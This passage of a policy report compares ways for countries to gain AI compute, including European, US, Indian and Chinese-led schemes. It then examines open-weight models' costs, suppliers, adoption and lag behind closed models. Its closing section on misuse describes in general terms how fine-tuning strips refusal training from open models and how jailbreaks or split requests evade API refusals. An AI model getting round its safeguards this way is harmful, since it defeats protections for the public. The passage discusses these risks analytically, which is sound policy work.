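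Many public supercomputers also have a queue all year, so they have no idle time for pooling to save. Connecting two machines that are always full only changes which users have to wait.

Even in that case, a pool can run jobs that no member could finish alone in a reasonable time. A training run of two million chip-hours would occupy a national centre with 800 chips for 104 days. The pool of 4,800 chips could finish it in 17 days, if the chips are at one site or the software can work across distant sites. For small countries, this second advantage may well be worth more than the savings on spare chips.

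Sharing also gives countries a reason to free-ride. With equal contributions, each of the nine countries would pay for 533 chips instead of 800. A country that paid for 300 and kept using 400 would save even more, but if several did this, the pool would always be short of chips. Members can prevent this by giving each country time in proportion to what it paid, but then the countries with the least compute get the least from the pool.

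### Europe's AI Factories

EuroHPC divides access to its supercomputers according to who paid for them. Its board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU pays part of the cost of each supercomputer, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. The common European share is 35 per cent of the time on the smaller machines and up to 50 per cent on the larger ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The countries that paid for the rest of a machine distribute the remaining time, so a country that contributed nothing can compete only for the common share.

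The arrangement also reduces dependence on any single host. EuroHPC has spread its machines across many countries, so a host that cut off its neighbours would risk losing access to theirs. But the spread also has drawbacks. According to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence* page, there are 19 AI Factories in 16 member states, backed by more than €2.6 billion from the EU and participating countries. The think tank interface found that they mostly offer general-purpose AI infrastructure and make little use of regional strengths. The only exception it identified was HammerHAI, which serves industries related to Stuttgart's carmakers. Users can send jobs from anywhere, but the advisers who help them are harder to move, so a factory far from any AI companies may have few people to advise.

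Small AI companies can use the machines for innovation free of charge, while other industrial users can pay per use. LUMI describes three kinds of access for industry. Beginners can get a small trial allocation within two working days. Experienced users who need up to 50,000 GPU-hours get an answer within four working days, and larger requests go to periodic reviews. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* limits the second kind to three months, so the maximum allocation can run about 23 GPUs continuously. On H100s running at 40 per cent of their theoretical peak speed, that would be about 7 × 10²² operations, or a seventh of the computation used to train Covenant-72B, which is enough to train a small model or fine-tune a much larger one.

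These approval times are short enough to resolve much of the usual complaint that public allocation is slow, but only for companies with modest needs. Slides from June 2025 list peer review times of six months for some traditional supercomputing applications and one month for scientific projects that use AI (EuroHPC JU, 2025). The industrial track could use at most 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share. On a machine where that share is half, industry would get free access to at most 15 per cent of the total time.

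Nationality rules exclude most countries in the compute desert. EuroHPC JU lists 44 eligible countries and territories for its older machines, including 17 outside the EU, such as Armenia, Türkiye, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Tunisia is the only African country on the list. However well the login system worked, the researcher in Nairobi could not apply on her own and would need a partner at an eligible institution.

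Demand has been substantial. Between December 2021 and January 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) awarded about 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of 62,000 each. (A node is one computer in the cluster, often with four accelerators.) These totals cover all kinds of science and measure time awarded, which is weaker evidence than a count of the resulting models or products.

EuroHPC had 30,324 GPUs at that point, with another 27,104 on the way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Even if every EuroHPC chip were as fast as an H100, though many are slower, the current and forthcoming GPUs together would make up about a third of one per cent of that total.

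### Gigafactories and the problem of ageing chips

The EU plans to address this gap by building up to seven AI gigafactories. Each must have at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors as the most powerful AI Factories, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Industry-led consortia will own the machines, and EuroHPC and the participating governments will buy time on them. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public role as that of an "anchor customer" whose guaranteed purchases should make private investors more willing to build. The EU and its members offer up to €10 billion and expect at least €20 billion from investors. Kalus's *EU Launches Call for Tenders to Establish Up to Seven AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that eighteen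 member states have joined the purchase.

If all €10 billion were spent on compute at an assumed €2 per chip-hour, it would buy five billion hours, enough to run about 114,000 chips continuously for five years. That is about twice the number of chips in EuroHPC's current and incoming fleet. But €10 billion is under 2 per cent of what the big American companies are spending in 2026 alone. Most of the European money will come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

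EuroHPC has postponed the deadline for bids, which was originally 12 November 2026. Bids for one of the call's two lots are now due on 4 February 2027, so that governments can finish their budget procedures, and bids for the other are due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027, and they have 18 months to start operating, so researchers are unlikely to use the first gigafactory before the second half of 2028.

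Chips improve quickly. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, a purchase equal to 1 per cent of the world's quarterly sales today will equal about 0.01 per cent in five years. The old chips will still do as much work as when they arrived, which will be enough for teaching, fine-tuning and most science, but they will be a poor way to keep up with the leading developers. Buying computing time instead of machines could pass the risk of outdated chips to the consortia, but only if the contracts let the public side move to newer chips or pay less for old ones.

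The plan looks weaker on its other aim, independence from foreign suppliers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) notes that each site needs an investment of at least €4–5 billion under a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model". Few European cloud companies could easily raise that. In March 2026 the German AI association KI Bundesverband (2026) asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium controlled by a large non-European cloud company. That would keep the operators European, but the chips will still largely come from abroad. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure the hardware. A European gigafactory would therefore protect its users more from the decisions of an American cloud company than from those of the US government.

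### American and Indian alternatives to a shared machine

The United States and India pool compute among their own researchers and companies rather than with other countries, and they rely much more on machines that private firms already own.

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began in January 2024 as a pilot led by the National Science Foundation. It combines time on federal supercomputers with contributions from companies, including $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft and $30 million of technology from NVIDIA. Researchers and teachers at American institutions apply with a proposal and pay nothing, and some small businesses with federal grants can take part. By August 2025 the pilot had supported more than 400 research teams. In 2023 a federal task force had proposed a far larger programme, costing $2.6 billion over six years. In 2025 the foundation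 offered up to $35 million for a centre to run the permanent version. That money would cover coordination but very few chips.

India approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.2 billion), about 44 per cent of it for compute. Indian start-ups, universities, students and public bodies rent GPUs from cloud companies at agreed prices, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the bill. By late 2025 the companies had offered more than 38,000 GPUs, at an average subsidised price of about 65 rupees (some 75 US cents) an hour. One start-up, Sarvam AI, received 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. That is about 18 million chip-hours, or some 360 times the maximum on EuroHPC's fast lane. India has given large allocations to a few developers, whereas Europe has spread its time across thousands of projects.

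| Scheme | Funding | Who may use it | Price | Allocation | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC AI Factories | Over €2.6 billion from the EU and participating countries | Users in the EU and associated countries | Free for research and small AI companies | Days for small industrial requests; about a month for AI science | 2,334 projects on all EuroHPC machines by January 2026 |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public; at least €20 billion private | Residents of participating states | Terms still to come | Consortia sell time to public and private users | None |
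| US NAIRR pilot | Federal agencies and company donations | Researchers and teachers at US institutions; some small firms | Free | Reviewed proposals | Over 400 teams by August 2025 |
| IndiaAI compute | Public subsidy of up to 40 per cent | Indian start-ups, universities, students and public bodies | About 65 rupees per GPU-hour | Application, then hire from a listed company | Over 38,000 GPUs on offer by late 2025 |

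These schemes raise the question of why anyone should build a shared centre instead of giving researchers credits to spend with a commercial cloud company. Researchers can use credits immediately, the company replaces the old chips, and nobody has to finance a building. In a discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution* (2026), Rajesh Nambiar, president of the Indian industry association Nasscom, recommended both cloud credits and shared GPU clusters for developing countries.

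Whether it is better to own chips or rent them with credits depends mostly on how busy the machines are. Suppose that owning a chip costs $1.50 an hour, used or idle, and renting one costs $3. A national centre that is half idle, like those in the nine-country example, pays $3 for each useful hour, so it saves nothing by owning. The pool, at 75 per cent use, pays $2. Real prices vary, but the pattern generally holds. Credits are better for a country with small or irregular demand, while a busy pool should own enough chips for its normal load and rent more at peak times. However, credits leave the buyer dependent on the companies that own most of the world's compute, and a donor can let donated credits expire.

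Nambiar also pointed out that many poorer countries lack reliable power, good connections and well-organised data. Credits at least avoid the power problem, since the machines run elsewhere. A data centre built in a country with frequent blackouts would need its own generators.

### A global facility on the model of CERN

None of these schemes is open to the whole world. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, proposes a global shared facility to give countries equitable access to AI infrastructure, and names CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a possible model. Governments founded CERN in 1954. Its member states pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. UNCTAD argues more broadly that the countries affected by AI have little influence over it. It cites the UN's AI advisory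 body, which found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance.

CERN's payment rule is a good answer to free-riding, because a country can't reduce its bill by promising to use the laboratory less. The rest of the analogy is less convincing, because thousands of physicists can analyse the same collisions without taking anything from each other, while an hour on an AI chip goes to only one user. A global facility would need rules for dividing time between, say, a Brazilian crop model and an Indonesian language model, and giving each country one vote would not settle which should get more.

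About 170 locally funded centres in some 40 countries store and analyse CERN's data. A similar network would suit AI better than one enormous building, because members could host part of the equipment and no single government could shut down the whole network.

By December 2026 there was still no global facility. The closest project in ambition was Europe's gigafactories, which the Commission presented in February 2025 as "akin to a CERN for AI", although private consortia will own them and their users must live in participating states. The UN has since created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which assess and discuss AI but do not provide computing power. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. Its target is $3 billion, less than the cost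 of one European gigafactory.

Pooling may stand a better chance among smaller groups of countries. Bella Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House told the same panel as Nambiar that global consensus on governing AI "is a no-go", but that countries with few resources might form coalitions and share compute. She added that they would also have to align some of their rules and make sure they achieved much more together than each could alone. The nine-country calculation suggests that this last condition is demanding, since a coalition might fail it if all its members want the machines in the same month.

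### What WAICO's members have agreed to

China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a much larger coalition, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025. Governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Caixin's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026) reports that the organisation, which is based in Shanghai, is outside the UN system. Guterres nevertheless attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Xi described it as a response to the Global South.

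*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had formally announced its membership before the signing. Of the 29 founders, 12 are in Asia and 10 in Africa, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (AsiaOne, 2026). The founders include Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

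Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement commits the organisation (WAICO) to broad aims: the purposes of the UN Charter, "extensive consultation", and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it in similar language. Neither account mentions a duty to share compute, a common fund or a right for members to use each other's machines. EuroHPC, by comparison, has published percentages of machine time, lists of eligible countries and deadlines for decisions. A WAICO member that wanted chips would have to negotiate for them, most likely directly with China.

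The United States did not join WAICO, and the only European founders named in the reports are Russia, Belarus and Serbia, none of which is in the EU. These absences limit how much compute the organisation could share. According to Epoch AI, countries other than the United States have received 28 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and part of that is in the EU and other places that have not joined. China received 10 per cent, which is probably most of what WAICO's members have.

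A pool dominated by China would benefit its members less evenly than a pool of nine equals. Small countries would gain a lot, since China's ordinary spare capacity could cover their busiest weeks. China would save almost nothing, because the small countries' few idle chips would not help at its own peaks. Sharing would be closer to aid than to mutual insurance, and it would last as long as the Chinese government found it useful. Members would also depend heavily on a single host, which EuroHPC's design avoids.

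China may still see good reasons to offer compute, including gaining influence over technical standards and customers for Chinese chips and models. The United States has a competing programme to export complete AI systems. So far, the clearest material advantage for WAICO members is favourable treatment under China's draft export rules for AI models, rather than any promise of computing time.

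## What a country gains when models can be downloaded

A country that uses another country's computers can lose access if the host decides to withdraw it. Downloaded models remain available for as long as the user has hardware to run them on.

### What users can do with the weights

A user who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without a connection to its maker, and sometimes without any connection at all. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model fits on the phone. Large language models need much bigger machines, but a hospital or ministry can run one in its own building.

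A country that downloads a model can also keep its data at home. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, point out that anyone from hobbyists to global firms can adapt an open-weight model while keeping ownership of their data environment. A hospital can run patient records through the model without sending them abroad, which privacy law may forbid. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. If the broadcaster used a foreign company's API, it would have to send the recordings away and rely on the contract to protect them.

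Researchers who download a model can record its internal calculations, repeat a test ten thousand times, and be sure that the model hasn't changed between tests. An API provider can update its model without telling anyone, so a regulator who repeats a safety test a month later may be testing a different model. Access to the weights makes hidden flaws easier to look for, though it doesn't guarantee finding them.

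Finally, a downloaded model keeps working if the supplier withdraws. API users can lose a model because of a government's decision, as some did when the United States suspended foreign access in June 2026, or because the price goes up. Mozilla reports that on 16 August 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level. Users who had the weights could keep running the model themselves or move to another company that hosted it. But the supplier also can't recall the file from people who misuse it.

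### A Japanese model on an American base

Countries can gain most from changing a model when they adapt it to their own languages. In December 2023, for example, researchers at the Tokyo Institute of Technology and AIST, a Japanese national research institute, released Swallow, which they built on Meta's LLaMA-2. Only about 0.1 per cent of LLaMA-2's training text was Japanese.

LLaMA-2 had so few Japanese tokens that it broke many words into tiny fragments. The researchers first added tokens for Japanese characters and words, which cut the number of tokens needed for Japanese text by about 44 per cent, so the model could write the same answer in little more than half as many steps. They then continued pre-training on about 100 billion tokens, mostly Japanese. API providers sometimes sell fine-tuning, but they don't normally let customers replace the vocabulary or retrain the model on this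 scale.

The largest version, with 70 billion weights, improved from 53 to 70 out of 100 on Japanese factual questions, from 36 to 48 on mathematical word problems in Japanese, and from 87 to 93 on common-sense questions. Its summaries got slightly worse, and its score on an English trivia test fell from 82 to 78.

The extra training took about 4 × 10²² operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. That is a twentieth of what Meta used to train the original model, and it would fit within the largest allocation on EuroHPC's fast lane. A country with one modest computing centre can therefore do this kind of training, if it can collect enough text in its language.

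The scores come from Swallow's own developers, and LLaMA-2 left a lot of room for improvement. Newer models start from a better position. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) lists support for 119 languages among the strengths of Alibaba's Qwen models, so the same work on a Qwen model would probably improve its Japanese less. The gain could still be large in a language that the big developers have neglected, but such languages usually have much less than 100 billion tokens of training text.

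### What a very large model costs to run

A country can download a model's weights for free but must pay for the machines to run them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). At 4 bits (half a byte) each, they occupy 1.4 terabytes and take about 31 hours to download at 100 megabits per second.

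To answer at a useful speed, K3 needs all its weights in the accelerators' fast memory. An accelerator with 192 gigabytes can hold a little under a seventh of them, so the weights alone need at least eight accelerators. A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed. DeepSeek's R1, for example, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to stay in memory. With K3's weights loaded, eight accelerators have 136 gigabytes left for the data it stores for each conversation. A few people with very long documents could fill that, so a busy service would need more machines.

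Renting a machine with eight accelerators costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year, assuming each accelerator rents for $3 an hour. Moonshot's API charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If there are three input tokens for every output token, a million output tokens and their input cost $24 through the API. Renting is therefore cheaper only if the machine generates more than a million output tokens an hour, or about 280 a second.

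The API generated about 33 tokens a second for each user, so the machine would have to generate eight or nine answers at once, day and night. If it ran only during an eight-hour working day, it would have to generate about 25 at once. A national health service could probably keep it that busy, but a university department probably couldn't. This calculation leaves out the engineers and a spare machine.

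Smaller models are much cheaper. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, has 27 billion weights, which take up 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit on a good gaming card. Mozilla finds that the best open model for a single server scores ten points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and the best for a single GPU scores 23 points below it. K3 scored 57 on the index at release.

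Countries without suitable machines can still benefit, because any cloud company can host an open-weight model if the licence allows it. Competition between hosts keeps the price close to the cost of the computing. Users can also switch to another host when the developer runs short of machines. Taboga reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions soon after K3's release because demand exceeded its capacity.

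### The main suppliers and their terms

Chinese companies supply most of the leading open-weight models. The terms below come mainly from *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who builds such models.

| Supplier | Country | Models | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Standard open-source licence |
| DeepSeek | China | V and R series | Standard open-source licence |
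| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi | K3: large hosting businesses need a separate agreement |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | GLM | GLM-5.2: standard; GLM-5.3: security review for the largest companies |
| Meta | US | Llama, Muse Spark Open | Own licences, with limits on use |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-OSS | Standard open-source licence |
| Google | US | Gemma | Standard since Gemma 4; Google could remotely restrict use of earlier versions |
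| Mistral AI | France | Mistral, Mixtral | Varies by model |

Other suppliers include MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi in China, and Nvidia and Amazon in the United States. Europe has fewer, including Mistral and a Swiss public consortium that has released a national model with its weights, data and training code.

For most users, a custom licence feels the same as a standard one. The difference matters to a company that wants to host K3 for a whole country, because it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million. Lambert notes that much of this licensing has never come before a court.

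American developers also build on Chinese models. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) summarises a report by Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with over 100 billion weights were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones.

### What the download figures show

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Chinese models accounted for 56 per cent of the downloads, although they had overtaken American models only in the summer of 2025.

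Other counts put China's share much lower. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 per cent for American developers. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share at 41 per cent over the past year. The counts differ partly because of their dates, since downloads of the Chinese models in *The ATOM Report* grew almost twelvefold in the year to March 2026. They also cover different models. Lambert and Brand included only prominent language models, while Hugging Face also hosts models for images, speech and other uses. About half of the site's downloads are of models from people or groups with no clear country.

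Counts of derived models (those made by fine-tuning or converting another model) also favour China. According to Lambert and Brand, 70 per cent of new derived models in February 2026 were based on Chinese models and 4 per cent on European ones. Constellation Research reports that Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen in August. By the end of November there were more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000. Different counting dates can't explain the gap, because Hugging Face saw only about 200 new ones a day. Alibaba may have included models on other websites, but Hugging Face's independent count is safer to use.

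Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, so a program that fetches a small model for a nightly test adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve ten million customers adds one. This inflates the numbers for small models. According to 华尔街见闻, models with under a billion weights account for 83 per cent of downloads of models whose size is known, and those with over 100 billion for 1 per cent. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) uses Hugging Face's internal data with duplicates removed, which is more precise but not available to outsiders.

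A bigger problem for governments is that these "country" figures record where the developer is based. They show that Chinese companies supply a large part of the world's open models, but not whether anyone in Kenya or Brazil uses them, or for what.

Records of actual use have other weaknesses. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, counts the tokens each one processes. Mozilla found that eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights, and that seven of those eight were Chinese. But OpenRouter handles under 1 per cent of the market, and its counts leave out models that people run on their own machines.

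Mozilla took part in a survey in which 79 per cent of developers used open models, 71 per cent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Developers complained most often about the cost of infrastructure, then about security and compliance. Only 17 per cent complained that the models weren't good enough. Many countries may find it harder to get engineers who can run a model reliably than to get a good model to download.

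### How much money open models save

By the most widely quoted estimate, users miss out on savings of $24.8 billion a year by not switching from closed to open models. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, examined prices and usage on OpenRouter, where closed models handled about 80 per cent of tokens despite costing six times as much as open ones on average. They looked for cases where an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks than the closed model people were using, and calculated the savings from switching. They then scaled the result up to the whole market, estimating savings of about 70 per cent of all spending.

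They also calculated how much users of open models had already saved compared with paying for closed ones. The savings were between $350 million and $1.23 billion, at most a twentieth of the $24.8 billion headline figure, which is therefore the wrong number to quote as the benefit that open models bring.

The larger estimate also assumes that only price and benchmark scores matter. Buyers may have had good reasons to pay more, such as reliability, a contract that makes the supplier liable, or the cost of rebuilding their software. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter data, found that even large price differences shifted only part of demand, and that buyers still used closed models for the most valuable tasks. Nagle is also the advising chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which promotes open software, as he states in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI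 Era* (2025).

The estimates omit some benefits, including the value of fine-tuned models like Swallow and of models that people run themselves. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that studies of the economic effects of open-weight models are still limited. All these figures are for the world market, so a finance ministry can't tell from them what its own country would save.

The discount is also smaller for the most capable models. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost a quarter as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and scored the same on the Intelligence Index, according to Luong. By July, K3 was priced much closer to its American rivals and wrote unusually long answers. Running the full set of tests with it cost $2,437, against $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29 per cent. The largest savings come from tasks that a cheaper, slightly weaker model can do well enough.

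### How far open models trail closed ones

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. Raschka (2026) measured the gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

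The lag of open models depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared. Measuring only on release days therefore gives a smaller lag than averaging over the whole year. Epoch AI uses a whole-year average, and its figure since January 2026 is four months, up from an earlier estimate of three.

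The choice of tests matters even more. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, and the difference suggests open models benefited more from this. The private tests may also measure skills at which open models are weaker.

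Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open models are six to seven months behind in cyber security, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. A British government institute estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Very long documents are another weak point. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 41 per cent, Mozilla reports. On some kinds of web design, open models were level or ahead.

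Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it would take a person. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one (2^(4.4/5.5)). When closed models can complete half of 12-hour tasks, open models should be able to complete half of tasks that take about seven hours. A country will notice this difference if it wants an AI system to run a research project, but hardly at all if it wants help with letters and spreadsheets.

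All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the strongest existing models may be larger by an unknown amount.

### Why companies and governments give models away

Many companies release models because they earn their money from something else. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and a developer who builds on Qwen may well rent Alibaba's machines. Nvidia and AMD sell chips. According to 华尔街见闻, the two companies published more new models on Hugging Face in 2026 than anyone else, many of them adapted to demonstrate their hardware.

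Share prices offer some support for this explanation. Taboga compared Chinese companies between 15 and 17 July 2026, around K3's announcement. Z.ai lost 35 per cent of its value and MiniMax 17 per cent, while Alibaba and Tencent each lost around 1 per cent. A new free model seriously threatens a company that mostly sells models, but is much less of a threat to one that sells cloud services or games. Companies also published results during those days, and fighting between the United States and Iran resumed, so K3 may account for only part of these losses.

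Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot can't rely on a large cloud business. A strong open release builds their researchers' reputation abroad and attracts customers to their own API, although rival hosts can undercut its price. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half its immediate cost, so developers must expect returns later. If those returns don't come, a company can stop releasing its models openly. Reports in late 2025 suggested that Meta, once the leading supplier of open models, might keep its next flagship model closed, though it has since released the weights of Muse Spark Open.

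Chinese companies have further reasons to release their models openly. Luong explains that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, which makes a closed model harder to sell. US chip controls limit how much compute Chinese laboratories can use, and they learn faster when they can build on each other's published work. Luong leaves open whether China chose this strategy or adopted it out of necessity.

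The Chinese government wants AI in the country's factories and public services, and would rather not depend on foreign technology. Provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou have offered cloud companies discounts of up to half on their power bills. Meinhardt and colleagues judge that state support contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, but that this support may not continue.

Free models also help Chinese diplomacy. They give China something to offer countries that can't afford American services, and engineers who learn on Chinese models may later favour Chinese standards and suppliers. In September 2026, President Xi Jinping proposed a Chinese-led community for open-source AI at the New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China. The community would support cooperation on developing and using large language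 models and offer seminars and training courses, according to *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs* (Stan, 2026). The day before, Xi had invited BRICS members to join WAICO.

The summit's joint declaration came out on Saturday 12 September, the day before Xi proposed the open-source community, and does not mention it. The declaration calls for international cooperation on access to AI resources, with attention to safety, security, inclusiveness and reliability. Stan concludes that the proposal failed to win over the other members. They may well have been unenthusiastic, but given the timing, the omission is weak evidence that they rejected it. No BRICS government has committed itself to the idea through the declaration.

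BRICS members can already download Qwen without joining the community, so the community would have to offer something else. Training courses could be very useful to countries that are short of engineers. Membership would matter more if China began to restrict its models, which it was considering at the time.

### What a free download leaves in foreign hands

A country that downloads a foreign model still depends on foreigners for chips, for knowledge of the training data and for the next version. Some of these dependencies cause trouble sooner than others.

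Losing the supply of chips takes the longest to cause trouble. Few countries make accelerators that can run K3, so most countries that download it have to import them or rent time on someone else's. But accelerators that a country already owns usually keep working for years after an export ban, while API access can end on the day of the decision to cut it off. Having the weights gives a government time to look for other suppliers, which is useful even if it never becomes self-sufficient.

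Undisclosed training data is harder to work around. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Users can train such a model further, as the Swallow team did, but they can't rebuild it without the data they object to. They also can't easily tell whether a high test score reflects skill or the presence of the test questions in the training data.

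The Swiss model avoids this problem because its developers published the data, but training it took far more computation. Its largest version, Apertus, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Estimated at six operations per weight per token, that is about 150 times the computation used for Swallow's extra training. The training also ran on Nvidia's chips, so Switzerland still depended on foreign hardware even with a fully public national model.

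If a supplier stops publishing, most downloaders will miss the next release first. An old model keeps all its abilities, but closed models improve so quickly that a government still using it could be a year behind within a year. For now there are plenty of alternatives, and some users switch easily. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of open-model use on OpenRouter fell from 37 per cent in January 2025 to nothing a year later, mostly because people moved to Chinese models. If several Chinese developers stopped at once, the best remaining open-weight model would be Ergo, which on 3 December was about three months further behind closed models.

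Switching to a new base model takes more work for a country that has adapted the old one to its own language, because the changes to the old weights don't carry over. The Swallow team has since repeated its training on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2. It could do so because it had kept its Japanese text, its tests and people who knew how to use them.

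## Misuse risks of publicly released weights

A downloaded model keeps working after its supplier withdraws, which helps criminals as much as hospitals. Developers and governments worry most about models that could help people break into computer systems or make biological weapons.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

An API provider can log and refuse requests, ban users, fix discovered weaknesses, and withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights. People can share copies and run them on private machines, where nobody else sees their requests.

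Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is one safeguard that stays in the downloaded file, but users can remove it by fine-tuning. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) removed it from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before its release. The model then refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on a test of graduate-level science. Other people have published "uncensored" versions of several open models.

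CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, distinguishes whether a model has dangerous knowledge from whether it will share it. Both matter for a closed model, but knowledge matters much more for an open-weight model because users can modify the model to stop it refusing. Developers have often reported their open models' refusal rates on unsafe prompts, but a determined attacker would use a version modified to comply.

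API safeguards also fail when users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusals, or split a harmful request into parts that look harmless. The provider can fix such a weakness for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch to it.

Hardware costs give some protection against misuse. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. But an attacker can rent enough accelerators to run Kimi K3 for roughly $24 an hour, so hardware costs mainly stop people who want to serve thousands of users.

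### The marginal risk test

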